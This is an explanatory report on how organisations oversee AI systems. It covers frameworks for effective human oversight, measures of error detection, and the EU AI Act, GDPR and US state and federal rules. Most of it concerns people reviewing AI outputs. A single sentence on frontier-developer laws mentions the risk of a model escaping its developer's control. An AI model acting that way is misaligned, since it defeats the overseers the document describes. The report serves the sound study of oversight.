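# Human oversight of AI inside organisations: what regulation requires and whether it produces people who can catch and stop failures

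## What is human oversight of AI, and when does an organisation have the capability to do it?

Human oversight of AI is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce harm. Examples include a radiologist checking what a program has flagged on a brain scan, a hiring manager setting aside a computer-generated score because the applicant's microphone was bad, and an engineer noticing over several weeks that a credit model has begun to turn down more people from one district. An overseer is a person an organisation assigns to this work. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which are those in categories, such as hiring or credit scoring, to which the Act attaches its main duties.

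Two kinds of organisation share the job of human oversight. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system in its own work. If a company sells a scan-reading program to 40 hospitals, the company is the provider and each hospital is a deployer with its own scanners, overseers and night shift. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both provider and deployer.

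### Three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of human oversight from twenty researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy, law and related fields. It describes oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law indicates that they should. Under this definition, an employee who happens to spot a mistake is not an overseer, because nobody assigned or trained them to look for it.

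The group considers oversight effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. The least demanding way to achieve this is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder, since the overseer has to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. Synergy is the hardest, since the overseer has to reject the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, so that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

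One of the group's worked examples is a program that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding inside the skull. It marks suspect regions, attaches a probability score and moves worrying scans up the radiologist's queue. Three sets of people oversee it.

| Layer | Who monitors | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist who reports the scan | One patient's images, with the program's flags, heat maps and confidence scores, plus earlier scans and clinical details | That patient's report: ignore or override the output, look again, get a second opinion, alert the stroke team |
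| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Figures across many cases, weekly or monthly: alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing times | The program and its use: retrain it, redesign its alerts, restrict it to certain patients, suspend it |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse event reports, negligence claims, signs of use outside the approved purpose | The permission to use it: require retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |

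Each layer can miss problems. A radiologist reads one scan at a time, so may never learn that the program misses more bleeds on images from one particular scanner. The safety team can see that pattern in the monthly figures, although Gaube and colleagues list the risk that combining cases hides clinically important errors. The monthly figures also come too late to help the patient whose scan is being read. People in different layers therefore have to share information. In the worked case, a radiologist who finds a missed bleed corrects the report and files the discrepancy, a clinical safety officer looks for a pattern, and a governance committee may then limit the program to certain groups of patients.

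But adding overseers does not always improve oversight. When the group applied the same template to an AI system that scores recorded job interviews, it found a risk that each of two designated overseers would leave a problem to the other. The trade-off between detail and overview gets worse with AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling other software. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a user who approves only the general plan cannot catch a faulty low-level instruction, and an operator who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

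### What an overseer needs

Putting someone in one of these positions does not by itself make them effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer has to meet four conditions to be effective, and that meeting all four is enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Its reasoning is that to avert a risk, a person must have an action available that would avert it, know that the risk exists and which action to take, be able to carry out that action, and want to do so.

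Causal power means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its recommendation. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. In Britain in 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), points out that the external advisory group Ofqual had set up had no power over how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

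Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had the controls but lacked this knowledge. The aircraft's software, which was conventional automation rather than AI, sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots with inadequate training and little insight into the software hesitated or struggled to override it. According to the EDPS, this contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

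An overseer has self-control if they can choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep and seizures remove self-control, and boredom can too. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind drifts, the oversight fails, and the fault lies more in the job than in the person doing it.

An overseer may lack fitting intentions out of malice. For example, a racist who oversees university admissions could override the outputs that rank people of colour highly. Conflicting duties can also lead to bad oversight. Sterz and colleagues imagine a personnel manager who has to correct unfair scores but also has to invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict when the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Accountability may make overseers more attentive, but one who has to file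 a report after every override may let a bad output stand if the reasons for overriding it would be hard to explain.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list. They treat it as something that makes the conditions easier to meet, so a skilled overseer without authority remains ineffective. They also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An organisation that appoints an overseer without authority or information therefore cannot fairly blame that person afterwards. Gaube and colleagues note that such overseers are sometimes made scapegoats anyway.

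The account is vague in places, as the paper acknowledges. How much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the context, effectiveness comes in degrees, and experiments are needed to establish which working conditions help or hinder which of the four. Its main use is as a checklist before anything has gone wrong, when there are no harms yet to count.

### Measuring what an overseer catches

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, can undermine even an overseer who has all the formal powers. Sterz and colleagues explain that it is hard to avoid because the more reliably a system works, the more reasonable it is for a person to attend to something else, and if nothing bad happens for a while, carelessness becomes a habit. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions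 they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

Having the final decision does not protect people from automation bias. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's recommendation, which the EDPS treats as a classic case of automation bias. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of bias, however, because officers would also often agree with a tool that was often right.

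Telling these apart requires numbers. Suppose a bank employee reviews 1,000 outputs of a credit-scoring system, of which 50 are wrong. The employee rejects 40 of the wrong outputs and 95 of the 950 correct ones, or 135 in total.

- The override rate, the share of AI outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, is 135 in 1,000, or 13.5%.
- The hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches, is 40 in 50, or 80%.
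- The false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects, is 95 in 950, or 10%.

Now take a colleague who rejects 135 outputs at random. The override rate is again 13.5%, but so, on average, is the hit rate, which means about 7 of the 50 wrong outputs. A reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect hit rate and be useless. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, accordingly analyse oversight as signal detection, an approach from psychology that separates sensitivity (how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones) from response bias (how ready the person is to reject anything at all). The usual index of sensitivity is

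d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve, in standard deviations. The first reviewer scores about 2.1 and the random one zero.

An organisation can often calculate the override rate from its logs. The hit rate is harder to measure, because somebody has to know which outputs were wrong. One solution is to place known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among the real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. Without a test like this, a log full of approvals is ambiguous. It may reflect a strong model or a review that is only a formality, as *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) observes.

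### Operational capability

An organisation may be unable to stop a failing AI system even if its overseer has an excellent hit rate. Operational capability belongs to the organisation as a whole. It is the staff's demonstrated ability to notice an AI failure, interpret it, decide what to do, act in time and prevent a repeat. The first four steps follow the loop in Gaube and colleagues (monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene), and the last is part of their systemic layer.

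Suppose the head-CT program misses a small bleed and leaves the scan near the bottom of the queue. A radiologist has to notice the bleed by examining the image without assuming that an unflagged scan is normal. The radiologist then has to interpret the miss, which could reflect a known weakness, such as trouble with images blurred by a patient's movement, or be a sign that other unflagged scans also need an early look. Overriding the program, and perhaps ignoring its queue order for the rest of the night, takes authority as well as judgment. The radiologist also has to correct the report and reach the neurosurgeons while treatment can still help. To prevent a repeat, a safety team needs to search for similar misses, and a clinical lead needs to suspend the program for that kind of case and tell the vendor. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a weakness at any of them can let harm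 through.

The word "demonstrated" in the definition distinguishes capability from a document, a job title or a completed course. Financial auditors make a similar distinction. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets rules for the auditors of listed companies, and its *AS 2201* requires them to test both the design and the operation of a company's internal controls. A control has design adequacy, which the standard calls design effectiveness, if it would prevent or detect serious errors when people with the necessary authority and competence follow it as written. It has operating effectiveness if it runs that way in practice and the person who performs it has that authority and competence. The standard also ranks the evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff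 is not enough on its own to conclude that a control works.

In the hospital, a written rule that radiologists read each scan before looking at the program's flags can show design adequacy at most. To find out whether the rule works in practice, an auditor could question the radiologists, watch a shift, check the logs, or have a second radiologist re-read a sample of the scans. A title such as "AI oversight lead" shows less than the written rule does, because the holder may not be able to switch anything off. A course may well improve AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI systems with an understanding of their risks, but a certificate does not show whether its holder will catch a wrong output when busy.

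*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as calling for a human who is able to override the system, not merely one who is present. That ability is hard for lawyers and regulators to verify. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two extremes of compliance testing. One is a checklist, with items such as whether the organisation has made the overseer aware of the tendency to overtrust AI. The other is an empirical test, in which researchers record whether overseers monitoring a system for a set period detect faulty outputs and override them correctly.

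Checklists are cheap, but oversight that does not work can pass them. Tests are expensive, require specialists and may not carry over from one workplace to another, and it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat them as software and staff change. Testing is also difficult when people may disagree about the right answer, such as whether a ranking of job applicants was fair. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, for example by using a test where the checklist leaves doubt.

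AI laws oblige organisations to keep documents, commission audits, train staff and name overseers. It is unclear how this compliance work affects operational capability. It may build capability, since overseers can learn from a course where a program tends to fail, an audit can reveal a stop button that does not work, and a formal appointment can give an overseer authority they lacked. It may leave capability unchanged if the organisation practises symbolic compliance, adopting the structures the law requires without changing how the work is done. It may also reduce capability, if senior radiologists fill in forms during hours they once used to re-read scans, or if managers stop looking for failures themselves because an overseer has been named. Kasneci and Kasneci use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent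 judgment, though they don't estimate how common these are. An organisation's files can look much the same in all these cases, with the same overseer, certificate and audit report.

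## What do the rules require, and where do they ask for results?

A legal duty can require an organisation to have something (such as a written procedure), do something (such as report an accident) or achieve something (such as a system its staff can stop). An inspector can confirm that a procedure exists by reading it, but needs a trial to confirm that staff can stop the system. The table sorts the main oversight duties of the EU AI Act in this way. It mostly follows the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition that includes the July 2026 changes.

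| Duty | Who owes it | What the organisation owes | Have, do or achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | Provider | Written policies, procedures and instructions, including a list of who is responsible for what | Have |
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Both | A system that records events automatically, and logs going back at least six months | Have |
| Rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and some private deployers | A written assessment, including a description of the oversight measures | Have |
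| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | A plan and a system for following how the product performs in use | Have and do |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Both | Measures that support the AI literacy of staff | Do |
| Monitoring and suspension (Article 26) | Deployer | Monitoring in line with the instructions, warnings to the provider and authorities, suspension of a risky system | Do |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | A report within 2, 10 or 15 days, then an investigation and corrective action | Do |
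| Two-person check (Article 14(5)) | Provider and deployer | No action on a biometric match until two competent people have separately confirmed it | Do |
| Assignment of overseers (Article 26(2)) | Deployer | Overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Achieve, but with no stated level |
| Design for oversight (Article 14(1) and (4)) | Provider | A system that people can effectively oversee | Achieve, for the system |
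| Testing and accuracy (Articles 9 and 15) | Provider | Performance that meets thresholds set in advance | Achieve, for the system |

The clearest demand for a measured result is in the last row, and it applies to the AI system. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand, and Article 15 requires them to declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act sets no matching figure for the human overseer, such as a minimum hit rate or a limit on how many cases one person may review in a day.

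### What "enabled" means in Article 14

Article 14 places its duties on the provider. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider has to supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
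- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Much of this list matches the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. The powers to override and stop the system correspond to causal power, and understanding the system and interpreting its output correspond to epistemic access. Nothing in the list corresponds to fitting intentions, so a provider can satisfy Article 14 even if the overseer's manager punishes every override.

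The word "enabled" limits the duty to what the system makes possible. A provider breaches it if the stop button does not work, but has probably complied if the button works and a tired operator presses it too late. Some of the article's wording, such as "correctly interpret", implies success, and a provider would struggle to defend a display that most trained radiologists misread. But one person's mistake does not show a breach, and the article does not specify how many mistakes would.

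The second ability is weaker than the others, because an overseer can remain aware of automation bias and still give in to it. It takes experiments to find out whether awareness or training helps people catch more errors.

Other official wording is firmer. The Commission's summary of the article describes people who "must be able to" monitor, interpret and override the system, although the Commission notes that its summaries are not legally binding. The Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, states that oversight measures should, where appropriate, "guarantee" that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital does not create a duty of its own, and this one does not address how many errors the operator will catch.

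The two-person check in Article 14(5) is the Act's most concrete rule about what overseers do. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

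Article 12 also requires such a system to log who took part in the verification. An inspector could therefore find two names beside every match, but couldn't tell from them whether the second person looked at the faces or just agreed with the first.

### Overseers, records and incidents

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who "have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is the closest the Act comes to requiring operational capability. A bank breaches this requirement if its credit reviewer is well trained but has no power to change a decision.

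The article does not define "necessary", and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. One bank could give a reviewer 50 applications a day and another could give 1,000. A regulator might argue that the second reviewer lacks the necessary support, but would have to do so without a numerical workload limit to cite.

Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. This duty to act applies only once someone in the organisation has a reason for concern. The Act treats banks and other financial institutions as meeting the monitoring duty if they follow the governance rules of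 financial services law.

The rules require paperwork to be kept for much longer than evidence of practice. Providers must keep technical documentation and quality management records for ten years after the system goes on the market. Logs must be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. An investigator would use the logs to see how long a reviewer looked at a case and how often that reviewer disagreed with the system. If a company keeps its logs for only six months, its written oversight procedure could outlast the record of what the overseers did by more than nine years.

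Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. The provider must normally report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete if that is necessary to report quickly. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

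A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duties. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as summarised in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a provider counts as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours.

These deadlines limit how long an organisation can take to tell the authorities, and the final limit runs from when it becomes aware of the incident. Suppose a hospital's scan program misses bleeds for four months before anyone sees the pattern. The provider still meets the deadline if it reports within the limit once the hospital has noticed. If no one ever notices, the final limit never starts to run. Reporting on time is therefore weak evidence that staff can detect failures.

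### The new literacy duty and the postponed dates

Until July 2026, Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, so organisations must still make an effort but no longer have to work towards a sufficient level. The new text adds that they do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual.

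According to the regulation's preamble, lawmakers acted because stakeholders had reported that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation, and because data indicated an extra compliance burden, especially for smaller companies. They also wrote that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law threatens a penalty. In return, the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and a board of member-state representatives must recommend common objectives.

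A company could probably comply with the new Article 4 by giving staff a sensible course, without examining them. The amendment did not change Articles 14 and 26, which apply to overseers of high-risk systems. A company that deploys a hiring system will therefore still need overseers with the necessary competence, even though it does not have to bring the rest of its staff to any particular level of AI literacy.

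That duty does not apply yet. The amendment moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the rules because standards and national authorities were late. Until December 2027, a bank in the EU has a general duty to support its staff's AI literacy, but no duty under the AI Act to make sure that the person reviewing its credit model is competent.

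Article 73, which requires incident reporting, is in a chapter that still takes effect on 2 August 2026. But it covers high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Until those rules start, Article 73 seems to have little to apply to.

The Act exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before then is enough to qualify, so a company that lawfully sells its head-CT program to one hospital before August 2028 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

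The amendment also allows exceptions for some products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission has to specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Those include Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital would still have to assign competent overseers. For AI in machinery such as factory robots, machinery law will take over the design requirements, including those on human oversight. But the list of articles it has to reflect does not include Article 26, so the duty to assign competent overseers may not carry over.

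### Standards and guidance

European standards will define what much of this vague wording means in practice. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The first was EN 18286, on quality management. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

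The human oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is further behind. A factsheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists it as still under development, along with its companion parts on logging and transparency. The same factsheet lists a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists as published. A provider therefore has a recognised way to show that its management system is in order, but no agreed method yet for showing that people can oversee its product.

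The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are trying to catch up. They announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a draft can skip the formal vote if it passes its public enquiry. They then hold comments from the enquiry for the next version. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) reached the enquiry stage in May 2026. Skipping the vote saves time, but if specialists object to how a first edition treats oversight, companies may use that edition before anyone has dealt with the objection.

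The international bodies ISO and IEC have been working on their own guidance document about human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. It recommends practices but sets no threshold that a provider must meet. Following it would not give a provider the presumption of conformity that a harmonised European standard does.

The European Commission's guidance is also incomplete. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk. They are not binding, and the Commission has promised separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements. The July amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for post-market monitoring. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, which leaves providers freer to design monitoring that fits their organisation.

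### Laws that apply only when no human is really involved

The AI Act requires human oversight of risky systems, while data protection law often sets stricter rules for decisions that no human really makes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

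A decision with genuine human involvement falls outside Article 22, which gives companies a reason to put a person in the process. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token gesture is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice looked at who was deciding in practice, and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

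Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined that phrase in a report of 14 September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) recounts the committee's conclusion that a person's mere presence is not enough. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

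Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee recommends an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body, but its recommendations do not change the law.

According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the Commission's draft guidelines close the same loophole in the AI Act by keeping a system in the high-risk category if the reviewer a company adds cannot in fact overturn its output. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also lists among the draft's principles that a "human in the loop" is not enough.

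California's privacy regulator has written one of the most specific definitions of human involvement. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover significant decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing and health care, and businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business that claims to be outside the rules on this basis must be able to describe what its reviewer knows and does, but does not have to show how many errors the reviewer catches.

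Colorado has reduced its requirements. Its 2024 AI Act would have required deployers to run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments. Lawmakers postponed it to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the programmes and assessments but still requires notice to the people affected and a way for them to get human review of adverse decisions. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of hiring tools but has no rule about reviewers.

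For US federal agencies, the main text is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test the system before use, monitor it, train and assess its operators, and provide suitable human oversight with a fail-safe where practicable. They had a year to comply and must stop using a system that falls short, unless a waiver applies. The requirement to assess operators goes further than the EU's Article 4, although each agency decides what to assess.

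### Frontier developers

US state laws place separate duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. These laws focus more on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control, than on everyday decisions about loans or jobs.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

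New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and also requires a published safety framework, but allows only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

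SB 53 requires results in an unusual way, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. If the framework promises that a named team can shut down a model within an hour, a shutdown that takes a day may be a breach, but if it promises only that the company "maintains response procedures", almost any response will do. Developers therefore choose how testable their obligations are, and the threat of a fine gives them a reason to keep them vague. Publishing the framework gives them a reason to be specific, since outsiders can compare companies' promises. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also asks signatories to allocate responsibility for risk inside the company.

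### Can a regulator verify the capability?

Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 sets a standard regulators can hardly check. When an AI system produces a correct report, the report looks the same whether the overseer studied it or approved it without scrutiny. Bauer adds that overseers become less capable when the system is good. A regulator can see that the company assigned an overseer and paid for training, but Bauer calls these steps a poor proxy for capability.

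Bauer's proposed substitute is money. A firm that sells AI work with human backup could promise to pay the client if the work fails. Only a firm with real backup could afford a large enough promise, so the promise would separate it from firms whose overseers exist on paper. Let L be the promised payment, v the value of the job, and θ the probability that the client can prove a failure. The promise then has to meet three conditions:

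L ≥ v/θ, L ≤ K and L ≤ mv

where K is the capital the firm can actually pay from and m is the largest multiple of the client's loss that a court will enforce. The payment has to exceed v because some failures go unproven. For a job worth €100,000 and an even chance of proving a failure, the firm would have to promise at least €200,000. If courts enforce only compensation for the actual loss, m is 1 and the promise is worth at most €100,000. The client cannot then tell the good firm from the bad one.

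Proof is also harder if the checking tool runs on the same base model as the system it checks, because the two share some errors. This lowers θ and raises the payment the firm must promise. Bauer thinks that until the high-risk rules start in late 2027, only contracts like this can settle whether human backup is real.

The contract model is speculative. Bauer bases its numbers on legal sources rather than estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised human backup as an interest worth protecting with a larger payment. The argument about verification does not depend on the model and is more convincing, at least for a regulator who works from documents. Under Article 21, an authority can demand a provider's documentation and any logs the provider controls. Even complete logs would show only how often people overrode the system, not what share of its errors they caught.

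But Bauer goes too far in claiming that a regulator can verify capability no better than a client can. A regulator could use the empirical tests of overseers that Langer and colleagues describe to find much of what the files don't show, though this would take substantial resources.

That cost is also part of the case for flexible wording. A single required hit rate would not suit every task, since 80% might be excellent for spotting subtle bias in job interviews but unacceptable for spotting bleeds in the skull. Article 14 therefore requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Detailed rules would also burden small companies most, and a number written into law in 2024 could be out of date before it applied. A rule that prescribed one form of review might stop a hospital from finding a better one.

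The objection to flexible wording is that it can reassure the public without protecting anyone. Crick cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight, which argued that they often assume people can do things that evidence suggests they can't do reliably. If organisations may decide for themselves what "necessary competence" means and nobody tests the result, many are likely to choose the cheapest interpretation.

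Article 9 of the Act is flexible but still testable, because it requires each provider to choose metrics and thresholds that suit its system's purpose before testing, and sets no accuracy figure itself. It also requires testing to ensure that the system complies with all the requirements in that section of the Act, including Article 14. A regulator could therefore argue that providers must already test whether typical users can oversee the system, against a threshold chosen in advance. Neither the Commission nor a court has settled whether that reading is right. Even if it is, the test would cover the provider's product with typical users, and a deployer would still have no explicit duty to test its own overseers under its own working conditions.

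## How do organisations turn these duties into roles, documents and routines?

Suppose a bank buys a program that ranks job applicants. The program extracts details from each CV, converts them into a form that a computer can compare, scores each applicant against the job description and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final choice. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied a system like this with the compliance and software teams of a partner bank. Suppose also that a software company built the program on another company's language model. The software company is then the provider and the bank is the deployer.

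Because hiring is a high-risk use, the bank needs competent overseers, logs and monitoring by 2 December 2027. The table breaks this work into nine steps. The AI Act doesn't prescribe the sequence, and a small company might do several steps in one meeting.

| Step | Record it produces | Ability it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of AI systems in use | Recognising AI, including functions inside ordinary software |
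| Risk classification | A note of the category and the reasons | Applying the legal categories to how staff really use the system |
| Naming an owner | A name beside the system | None to fill in the name |
| Reading the provider's instructions | A sign-off, or a report on acceptance tests | Turning the system's known limits into rules for staff |
| Assigning overseers | A role description or letter | None to write the letter |
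| Training | An attendance list, perhaps with test scores | None to attend, some to pass a good test |
| Logging | An automatic record of outputs and decisions | None once the software works |
| Review | Minutes or a monthly report | Seeing patterns across many cases |
| Escalation | An incident report | Recognising a failure and reaching someone who can act |

### Setting up the system

An inventory is hard to compile because AI often arrives as part of other software. The HR department may switch on a ranking function in an applicant database it has used for years, and the compliance office might never hear of it. Article 26 doesn't require deployers to keep an inventory, but without one the bank can't know which systems it has to oversee.

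Classification is easy for a program sold to rank applicants, because the Act lists the evaluation of candidates among its high-risk uses. It is harder if the bank bought a program to schedule interviews and recruiters have started treating the order in which it lists names as a ranking. Whoever classifies the program has to know what recruiters do with it as well as what the contract covers.

The bank then names an owner, perhaps the head of recruitment, who is responsible for the program but may never look at an individual ranking. The owner has to turn the provider's instructions into rules for staff, because a signature on the instructions shows only that somebody received them. If the provider warns that the program is less accurate for people with career breaks, the rule might be that a recruiter reads those CVs in full.

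The recruiters become the overseers, but they have to escalate problems to people outside their team. A recruiter who notices that the program keeps ranking parents returning to work near the bottom needs to know whom to call, and that person needs the authority to suspend the program in the middle of a hiring round.

### Spain's worked example

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a guideline on Article 14 that covers many of these steps. It developed the guideline with companies and experts during a pilot of its regulatory "sandbox", a scheme for trying out the Act's requirements. The guideline is not binding and predates the July 2026 amendment. It uses two invented systems as examples, one that proposes how much aid a family should receive and one that proposes doses for an insulin pump.

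The provider supplies the monitoring screens, the means of switching the system off and a guide to governance. The deployer adapts that guide to its own staff and procedures. It also runs acceptance tests before using the system and is responsible for checking afterwards that the system's behaviour still meets the Act's requirements. AESIA wants a mixed team of business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors to follow the system from its design onwards, with regular risk assessments and training for everyone who interacts with it. The organisation should assess whether people have absorbed the training, and pay special attention to training when the provider releases a new version.

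The deployer also chooses how closely people check the system. A person can validate each action before it takes effect ("human in the loop"), or the system can act first and a person can reverse the action later ("human on the loop"). AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even when there are many cases, because a harmful action may be hard to undo. But it acknowledges that people often can't check every action at high volumes. Neither AESIA nor the Act limits how many cases one person may validate in a day.

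Whichever arrangement the deployer chooses, the system records both its proposed action and the responsible person's final action. At the bank, this record would show each recruiter's override rate but not the hit rate.

AESIA proposes that the provider build a "forced error" mode, a form of seeded-error test, into the system. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and give the correct one. The deployer runs this test before the system goes live and again as a training exercise, then analyses the answers to judge how well people can oversee the system.

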